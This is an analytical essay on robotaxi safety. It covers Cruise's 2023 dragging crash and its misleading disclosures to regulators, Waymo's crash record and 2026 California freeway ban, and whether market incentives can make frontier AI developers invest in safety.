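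The department had filed about 55 such reports in a little over a year, most of them since April 2023, according to Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023). They covered both Cruise and Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state officials, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles" (KALW, 2023). Some residents put traffic cones on the cars to stop them moving, and others slashed the tyres.

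The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxis alongside the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), still voted 3–1 on 10 August 2023 to let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could already give free driverless rides across the city but could charge only at night and in limited areas, according to CPUC (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers. He had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021 and had declined to withdraw from the vote. The city asked the commission to put its decisions on hold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the protest group Safe Street Rebel promised "more cones".

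Within days, robotaxis had frozen at intersections and blocked emergency crews again. A Cruise car also collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency, and a passenger went to hospital. Cruise agreed to take half its San Francisco fleet off the streets, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*. Months of complaints had not led to such a cut. But halving the fleet did not make each remaining car any less likely to get in the way.

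### Why the car dragged her

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and later fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what followed. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press.

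| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| 0.8 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| Impact | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.8 seconds after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
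| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

How Cruise's software responded to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. A frontal impact like this one should have led to an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less serious, so the car would pull over to get out of traffic.

The software worked out where the impact was from its latest record of where nearby objects were. Just before the collision, the car's lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg, sticking out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. The software briefly detected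 her legs under the car but did not track them.

This failure differed from the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Cruise's software also had trouble classifying the woman its car hit, but that did not cause the dragging, because after a collision the software responded to any object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

Once she had landed in its lane, the car could hardly have avoided her. At 8.2 metres per second, it covered about 6.4 metres in the remaining 0.78 seconds. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed

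8.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 4.8 metres to stop

That left the car 1.6 metres, or about a fifth of a second, to react. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have given it more time, though Exponent thought even that might not have been enough. The dragging is harder to excuse, because Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

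### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

The first news reports blamed Cruise alone, and a fire department statement left out the Nissan that had hit the woman first. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her, and its leaders concentrated on correcting the story.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer named Matt Wood told colleagues online that the car had moved forward after its first stop, apparently with the woman underneath. By the time Cruise met officials that day, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed all of it and to answer any questions. Wood played the video from his home computer, but his internet connection kept failing.

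| Officials briefed on 3 October | Could they see the dragging on video? | Did Cruise tell them about it that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Unclear because of connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | No, the video cut out, but Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon | No |
| DMV and state highway patrol | Disputed; they did not receive a copy until 13 October | No |
| CPUC, by telephone | No, and the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show it | No |
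| City transport, police and fire officials | Yes, several times | Only when they asked |

Cruise had prepared for questions about the dragging. Notes from a meeting before the NHTSA briefing record a company lawyer calling the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the video failed and nobody asked about the dragging, the Cruise team did not mention it. According to second-hand accounts, an employee who had attended the DMV briefing was relieved that officials had not noticed.

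Cruise was even less open with reporters. At a meeting that morning, its leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement or release the full video. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior members of the communications team knew this was false. Aaron McLear, the head of communications, wanted to avoid more coverage and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

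Fear of bad publicity had made Cruise keen to correct a mistake that hurt it, but reluctant to reveal a fact that would hurt it more. Suppose admitting a fault costs a firm R in lost business. If it hides the fault instead, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses R plus an extra penalty, X, for having hidden it. Hiding the fault pays only if

p × (R + X) < R

where p is the chance of discovery. If R is 4 million and X is 12 million, hiding pays only when that chance is below 25%. For Cruise, discovery was almost certain, because more than 100 employees knew and NHTSA had the video within hours. X turned out to include its permits. A firm weighing these costs calmly would have disclosed everything, so Cruise's silence looks more like the result of panic over headlines than of careful calculation. Market pressure can't be relied on to make firms honest if their managers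 stop thinking ahead during a crisis.

Cruise's silence also let cars with the fault stay on the road. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks. If the DMV had understood on 3 October what the car had done, it could have intervened sooner.

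### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former workers, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA that afternoon and played it to city officials. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been foolish to show it to other agencies that could tell the DMV.

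But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Its finding also does not cover the press. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argued in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation, thought Cruise had probably been more open than most big technology companies would have been. If so, the software industry's habits do not prepare companies well for running machines that can kill people.

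Cruise's written reports were harder to defend than its briefings. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to lawyers who did know. The first report left out the dragging, and so did the second, a week later. After GM urged a closer review, the third report, on 2 November, included it.

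In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, adopt a safety compliance programme and report annually to prosecutors, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission makes it hard to believe that bad internet and poor coordination explain the whole affair, though it does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, which Cruise summarised as applying to the spoken briefings.

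### From suspension to closure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise cars behave around pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless service nationwide |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars |
| By mid-December 2023 | Vogt and other leaders leave; Cruise cuts 24% of its jobs, about 900 people |
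| May 2024 | Cruise announces new tests in Phoenix with human drivers on board |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay the $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding robotaxis |

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the car had behaved dangerously after hitting a pedestrian and because Cruise had not disclosed this, which made it harder for officials to judge whether its cars were safe. Public anger seems to have mattered less. On 3 October, despite months of complaints from the city, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. Over the next three weeks, his department learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian and concluded that Cruise had misled it.

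Cruise's opponents did help the facts come out, though, and city officials might have asked fewer questions if they had trusted the company. Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told *Forbes* about the dragging, and the magazine published the story on 6 October. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Fines and damages added up to less than $13 million, a small part of the cost. Cruise offered to pay the CPUC $112,500 on top of the criminal fine. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reports that it also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, and a former employee told Mathews that GM was offering staff less than half the previous price for their Cruise shares. This is a kind of market rejection,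 but GM made these cuts when Cruise could no longer run its business in California, so the accident's effect on GM's confidence is hard to separate from the effect of the suspension.

GM gave other reasons for leaving the robotaxi business altogether, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses since GM took control, on revenue of less than $500 million. Ford had closed its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it expected no profit for years. GM's shares rose about 3% after it announced the exit, which suggests that investors were glad to see the spending end.

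The competition GM cited was more closely tied to the accident. Cruise had been the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and on the morning of the suspension GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was still promoting Cruise's expansion plans to analysts. Waymo then spent more than a year expanding while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road. GM kept funding Cruise for almost 14 months after the suspension, so the accident did not make closure inevitable. The accident did, however, end Cruise's lead and delay the revenue that might have justified further losses. It probably brought forward an exit that the losses had already made likely.

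### A safer car that never returned to service

Cruise did fix the fault, and it told NHTSA that its new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. As with Uber's repairs, the engineers knew exactly which crash the new version had to handle. Cruise also planned to remap each city before returning, which might have caught errors like the one in the lane data. Its new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any expansion, even of cars with human drivers. Some former employees who had thought the company was expanding too quickly welcomed the slower pace.

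These changes improved safety practice, but GM closed the robotaxi business before driverless cars with the new safeguards carried passengers again, so the safeguards' effect on injuries is unknown. GM moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance systems. Their work there may have made other cars safer, but a human still has to supervise those cars.

Closing a company removes the danger from its cars but doesn't make any car safer. The effect on injuries depends on how people travel instead. Suppose Cruise cars injured two people per million miles, human drivers injured three, and a safer robotaxi company's cars injured one. Shifting a million miles of Cruise trips to human drivers would add one injury, shifting them to the safer company would prevent one, and splitting them evenly would leave the total unchanged.

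Cruise's record is too short to show which of these is closest to the truth. The company said the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but one injury is too few to establish a rate. The crash that ended Cruise also began with a human driver, who would have hit the woman even if the city had had no robotaxis.

A company can also move its cars to another state. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, California had twice suspended the permit of another developer, Pony.ai, which later moved its operations out of the state. There is no evidence that Pony.ai moved to avoid safety rules.

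It is also hard to credit the crash with safer practices at rival companies. Waymo was already more cautious and had driven 20 million miles with human drivers before removing them. Tesla was not open about its own robotaxi crashes even after what happened to Cruise.

### California's new rules

The most durable change came from the state DMV, which adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 and set them out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several of the rules address problems that San Francisco had in 2023.

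| Problem in 2023 | Rule adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robotaxis drove into emergency scenes | Officials can close an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes |
| Firefighters had to deal with stalled cars | Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls |
| Cars broke traffic rules with no driver to cite | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
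| The DMV lacked a full account of a crash | Companies must report more about collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |
| The DMV suspended the whole driverless service | It can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather |

A company must also submit a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the equivalent federal reports are still voluntary. California's new requirement resembles what the NTSB asked of Arizona after the Uber crash, but it came more than six years after that request.

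The safety case will probably matter more than the minimum test mileage. A company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Cruise had driven about 50 times that total before it injured a pedestrian. If such a crash happens about once in five million miles, there is only a 2% chance that one would occur in 100,000 miles of testing. Reviewers could find a similar fault sooner by asking what the car does after a collision when it has lost track of the person it hit. The DMV can also refuse or revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", a phrase that fits the dragging well.

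The DMV did not mention Cruise when it announced the rules, and it was still revising them in early 2026, more than two years after the crash. Many of the provisions deal with blocked fire engines and emergency scenes, which the city had complained about before the crash. The CPUC approved the expansion in August 2023 despite those complaints, but they appear to have influenced the DMV's rules. But the SFMTA, the city's transport agency, objected that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and dropped a requirement for an outside signal showing when a car would stay stopped.

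The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. From the same date, police could issue notices of noncompliance, and companies must respond to them within 72 hours. Covington reports that California's Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

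## Waymo: growing use and two freeway stops, 2025 to 2026

On 11 November 2026, just over six months after adopting its new rules, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, and its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars had kept driving into freeway construction zones, even after a recall meant to stop this. Waymo made the first corrections itself, and the DMV intervened when those corrections failed. There is little sign that riders left.

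### More rides and more parking tickets

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported that by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week on surface streets alone. eWeek had expected a million a week by early 2026, but the shortfall probably reflects a lack of cars more than a lack of customers. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives*, reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months.

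Most people told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but a taxi company can grow quickly with only a small minority of the population as regular customers.

People who never ride in a Waymo have less influence over the company. In San Francisco, its parking tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, and it got another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. Some of the increase must reflect a larger fleet. The cars blocked traffic and bike lanes and took spaces meant for tour buses. Waymo says it is working on its parking, but the fines give it little reason to hurry. They have totaled about $957,000 since January 2025, or roughly $12,000 a week, which is very little for a company with thousands of cars.

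### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record and an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
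|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

For the human figures, Waymo takes police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. Finally, it adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which federal researchers put at 32% of the total:

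actual injury crashes = reported injury crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This adjustment raises the human injury figure by 47%, but without it Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

Waymo had only three serious crashes, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if its cars would normally have had nine over that distance, the reduction would be about 85%. Deaths are still too rare to compare reliably, since human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance at the national average rate.

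The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

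The two sources differ more on individual cities. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. IIHS found a 35% reduction in reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix, and a 4% increase in Austin, where it had little data. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and Waymo's weighting of busy streets may explain part of the gap too. Waymo's overall advantage is well established, but the size of that advantage in any one city depends heavily on the method.

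Other drivers seem to cause many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

### What the crash figures leave out

The most important omission for the events of 2026 is freeways. Waymo's figures for human drivers cover only surface streets, so they can't show whether its cars are safer than people at freeway speeds. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads.

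Crash counts also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a collision, such as speeding through a construction zone or delaying an ambulance. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, which appears to copy articles from The Verge, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from miles driven a year ago may not apply to today's cars. He also thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. By Waymo's figures, its cars are about 19 times safer for serious injuries on surface streets, but only about 5.6 times safer for injuries of any kind.

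IIHS agrees that the cars crash less but considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). IIHS researchers had to classify crashes by reading written descriptions, which will become impractical as the number of crashes grows.

### Sixteen cars in construction zones

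Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its vehicles first entered construction zones, as far as is known, five months later. Waymo describes these entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo limits freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
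| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates their software |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides begin to return, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
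| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |

In May, the software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It could steer a car through a row of cones into a closed lane to get around a slow truck, which a human driver usually knows not to do. All the cars run similar software, so several can make the same mistake at a closure, and seven did so on the same day.

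Road workers were most obviously at risk, and they had not chosen to use the service. But some riders were also in danger. Passenger Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a trip along US 101 when his car reached a construction zone, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He wrote on X that it had "blasted through cones" and that he "felt utterly helpless". Riders who read that have reason to avoid freeway trips for their own safety, as well as out of any concern for the workers.

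The recall made the cars better at recognising construction zones, slowed them down when they might be in one, and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. These changes to safety practice came after the April measures had failed to prevent the May entries. In November three more cars drove into a construction zone.

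The recall may still have reduced the risk. The cars entered construction zones 13 times in about five weeks in April and May, compared with three known entries in the 14 weeks after public freeway rides returned. It is impossible to tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The DMV may also know of entries it did not mention.

The Interstate 280 incident exposed a problem that the recall had only partly covered. Police had slowed traffic behind their patrol cars to clear debris from the road. The Waymo edged towards a gap, and an officer swerved to block it, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The new software responded better to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but that improvement may not have applied to a moving roadblock on an open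 freeway.

The DMV's order covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department has not said how long that might take. On 20 November, Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that Waymo was still keeping its passenger service off freeways across the country. It continued to test on freeways not covered by the ban, with trained staff behind the wheel.

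### Did a viral video cause the ban?

News coverage of the ban began only after the DMV imposed it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department confirmed the order in an email on 17 November, six days after it took effect. But ABC7, a local television station, had shared video of the Interstate 280 incident on 10 November, the day before the order, and a week later the video had more than 3.3 million views.

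Publicity may have mattered, given the timing. The highway patrol said it had not contacted Waymo about the incident, so the DMV may have learned of it from the video. But the police or Waymo could also have told the DMV directly. Under California's 2026 rules, an officer can report a driverless car's violation as dangerous, and the company must then pass the report to the DMV within 24 hours.

The DMV's stated reasons suggest that it acted more because of the construction zones than the viral video, which showed no construction zone. Its spokesman told ABC News (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026) that the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. The department also emphasised that earlier corrections had failed. It kept the order quiet for almost a week, which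 it would have had little reason to do if it had acted mainly to calm public anger. Publicity may have hurried the decision, but another failure after a recall was enough to justify it.

It is harder to tell how much publicity influenced Waymo's decisions in May. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, says that Slade's video led to the pause and the recall. Slade posted about his ride on 19 May, the same day that Waymo's safety committee met and restricted freeway driving. The recall report attributes the decision to the seven entries and does not mention the video. Waymo had also imposed limits a month earlier, after the Phoenix entries and before Slade's ride, which suggests that it did not need a viral post to act.

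The nationwide pause in November went further than the law required, since the DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its cars' performance in its other markets. It also had financial reasons to be careful. If one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix just after California had declared the cars a hazard, a jury might have awarded heavy damages, and other states could have imposed their own bans. Waymo was also planning to multiply its fleet by five, so it had reason to want the public's trust. It told reporters that it took public feedback seriously, but that remark doesn't show which of these concerns mattered most.

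None of this clearly shows that the market rejected Waymo. Waymo lost its freeway business because the company and the DMV stopped the service, and the company reported no fall in rides on surface streets.

### Floods and blocked ambulances

SFist (2026) reported that Waymo issued a recall in early May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded areas. About two weeks later, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather. As on the freeways, the recall came first, and Waymo still had to stop the cars when the danger returned. Waymo seems to have made both decisions without an order. But recalls are a formal process overseen by federal regulators, so a company that delays one risks more than bad publicity.

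Texas introduced stricter rules for the whole robotaxi industry after incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Fleets will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will supervise them more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The blocked ambulance at the Austin shooting is unlikely to have prompted the rules by itself, because EMS1 reported them in June, about three months later, and regulations usually take longer than that to write.

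As in San Francisco in 2023, these incidents mainly affected emergency crews and the people waiting for them, not passengers. The need to keep its state licence therefore gives Waymo a stronger reason to prevent them than the fear of losing riders.

### When backlash could cost lives

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, public hostility could do harm by keeping the cars off the road. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, responds to the IIHS study by arguing that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a terrible record from human drivers.

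Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two medical analogies from this dispute. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* compared driverless cars to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early and give it to everyone. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year. Someone who co-wrote a book on automated driving replied that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries, even if some patients would have died anyway.

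The second comparison, to drug trials, is weaker than it sounds because patients agree to take part in a trial, whereas a road worker never agreed to share a closed lane with a Waymo. Researchers do expect some deaths in trials of treatments for serious diseases, and they judge a drug by whether patients who receive it do worse than those who don't. But a good average record does not settle whether it is fair to expose a road worker to a danger the company already knows about.

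A rough calculation shows what excessive backlash could cost. Waymo said in an earlier update that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Suppose that a public outcry halves this for one year, and that average human drivers cover the missing 104 million miles. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, and Waymo's cars have about 0.01. The outcry would then cause

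104 × (0.21 − 0.01) = about 21 extra serious-injury crashes

If half of those trips didn't happen, the figure would be about 10. If Waymo's advantage were also half as large as it appears, the figure would be about 5.

Suppose the outcry made Waymo's cars perfect when they returned. Without that improvement, they would have had about two serious crashes a year at the old mileage, so it would take ten years of perfect driving to make up for the 21. At five times the mileage, it would take two years. Cutting the whole service to force an improvement is therefore hard to justify on Waymo's record so far, although the case is stronger if the company is about to expand.

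This calculation assumes that the past record includes every serious danger, but it may not include rare disasters, such as a car hitting a road crew at freeway speed and injuring several people. The California order dealt with that danger while leaving the surface-street service running, so it avoided most of the harm in the example. It may still lead to some injuries, because passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now ride with a human driver or take a longer route on surface streets, where crashes are more common per mile. Without a comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers on freeways, nobody can tell whether the ban has prevented more injuries than it has caused.

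## The argument that customers will make frontier AI safe

Waymo's riders had little to do with the changes it made to its cars. Customers may have more influence over frontier AI companies, since many of these customers are businesses that use a model every day and could switch to a rival's. If those businesses prefer safe models, competition might create some of the pressure to improve safety that came from regulators and courts in other industries.

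### Why safety might sell

Suppose a travel company uses an AI model to answer customers' questions. If the model invents a refund policy, the travel company loses money and has a reason to change supplier. Developers can therefore win business by making their models more reliable, and their rivals have to catch up. This commercial pressure can act before officials understand the technology and write rules.

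Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' flaws to a carmaker's crash tests. A video of a dummy flying through a car window is alarming, but it can help sell the car if buyers learn that the maker then improved the design. More than 300,000 startups, developers and companies were using Claude in some form. She said that by selling them a model that made up fewer facts and produced less harmful content, Anthropic was in effect setting minimum standards for the industry.

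Fortune has also linked Anthropic's emphasis on safety to its success with large businesses, although those businesses may have chosen Claude mainly because it performed well. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the model is, and that it wanted its rivals to follow its example.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, emphasizes engineering more than sales. TechSpot quotes him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. TIME's editors added a note about the trial and error this involved.

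In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI makes a similar case for releasing models gradually. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump, but it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, it argues, each release teaches developers how to make the next one safer, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had earlier reported that the misuse it saw often differed from the misuse it had feared most, and that basic safety research made models more useful commercially.

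Even at Anthropic, confidence in the market is limited. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and the company's chief executive, worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that he wants heavier regulation of AI.

### Where markets, lawsuits and rules fall short

OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave the fullest early analysis of these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI companies have the same reasons to be careful as other companies, but that those reasons are weaker for AI companies.

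| Source of pressure | How it encourages safety | Why it may be weak for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They pay more for safer products and avoid firms with bad records | They cannot easily judge a complex model, and other people may suffer the harm |
| Liability | Firms pay the people they injure | Harm may have no clear cause, or cost more than a firm or its insurer can pay |
| Regulation | Officials require precautions in advance | Officials need detailed technical knowledge, and firms can move abroad |

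The developers may not understand the danger either. Like AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, they may trust their software too much.

Competition can then make matters worse. Suppose three companies are developing similar models, and the first to finish will win the most customers. One skips a month of testing to get ahead, so the other two do too. They finish in the order they would have anyway, but with more dangerous models. In the precaution formula, the race raises the cost of testing, because a delay now also loses customers.

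Drug companies compete fiercely too, yet they rarely cut safety to the minimum. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who together have made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with proven safety, whereas buyers of AI struggle to evaluate it and may put performance first. Doctors can act on that preference largely because the law requires drug companies to run trials.

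Askell and colleagues deliberately examined a pessimistic case. They assumed that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, although latecomers can sometimes do better by copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes. They also treated companies as caring only about profit, while acknowledging that many employees care about the effects of their work. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain little by cheating and would all lose heavily from a race.

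### What economists' models predict

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market much like the one Daniela Amodei described. One developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The businesses lose money when the model gives bad advice, and either they or the developer can pay for more safety training.

The returns on that training diminish. In a simplified version of Tsoy's equation, a business's total cost is

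total cost = L ÷ n + n

where n is the amount spent on safety training and L is how severely accidents hurt the business. If L is 100, the cheapest choice is to spend 10 on training and lose 10 to accidents. If customers become four times as angry, L rises to 400 and the business spends 20. It then has half as many accidents.

In Tsoy's model, competition leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a safer business takes customers from the others. The developer, however, may spend too little. Suppose safety work costing 6 million would save ten businesses 1 million each. If the developer can recover only half of that 10 million through higher fees, it gets 5 million, which is less than the work costs, so it declines. The model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes.

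In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two companies, each of which can release a possibly unsafe model immediately or test it for a period first. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market but reveals whether the model is safe, which helps the rival because the two models are similar. When danger is fairly unlikely, competition can make both companies release too early. When the risk is higher, each may wait and let the other experiment on the public. When it is very high, neither releases its model.

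According to Choi and colleagues, a single company will time its release well if it bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. For example, a company that keeps a quarter of the value its model creates should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two companies, this is not enough, because each can still gain by releasing first.

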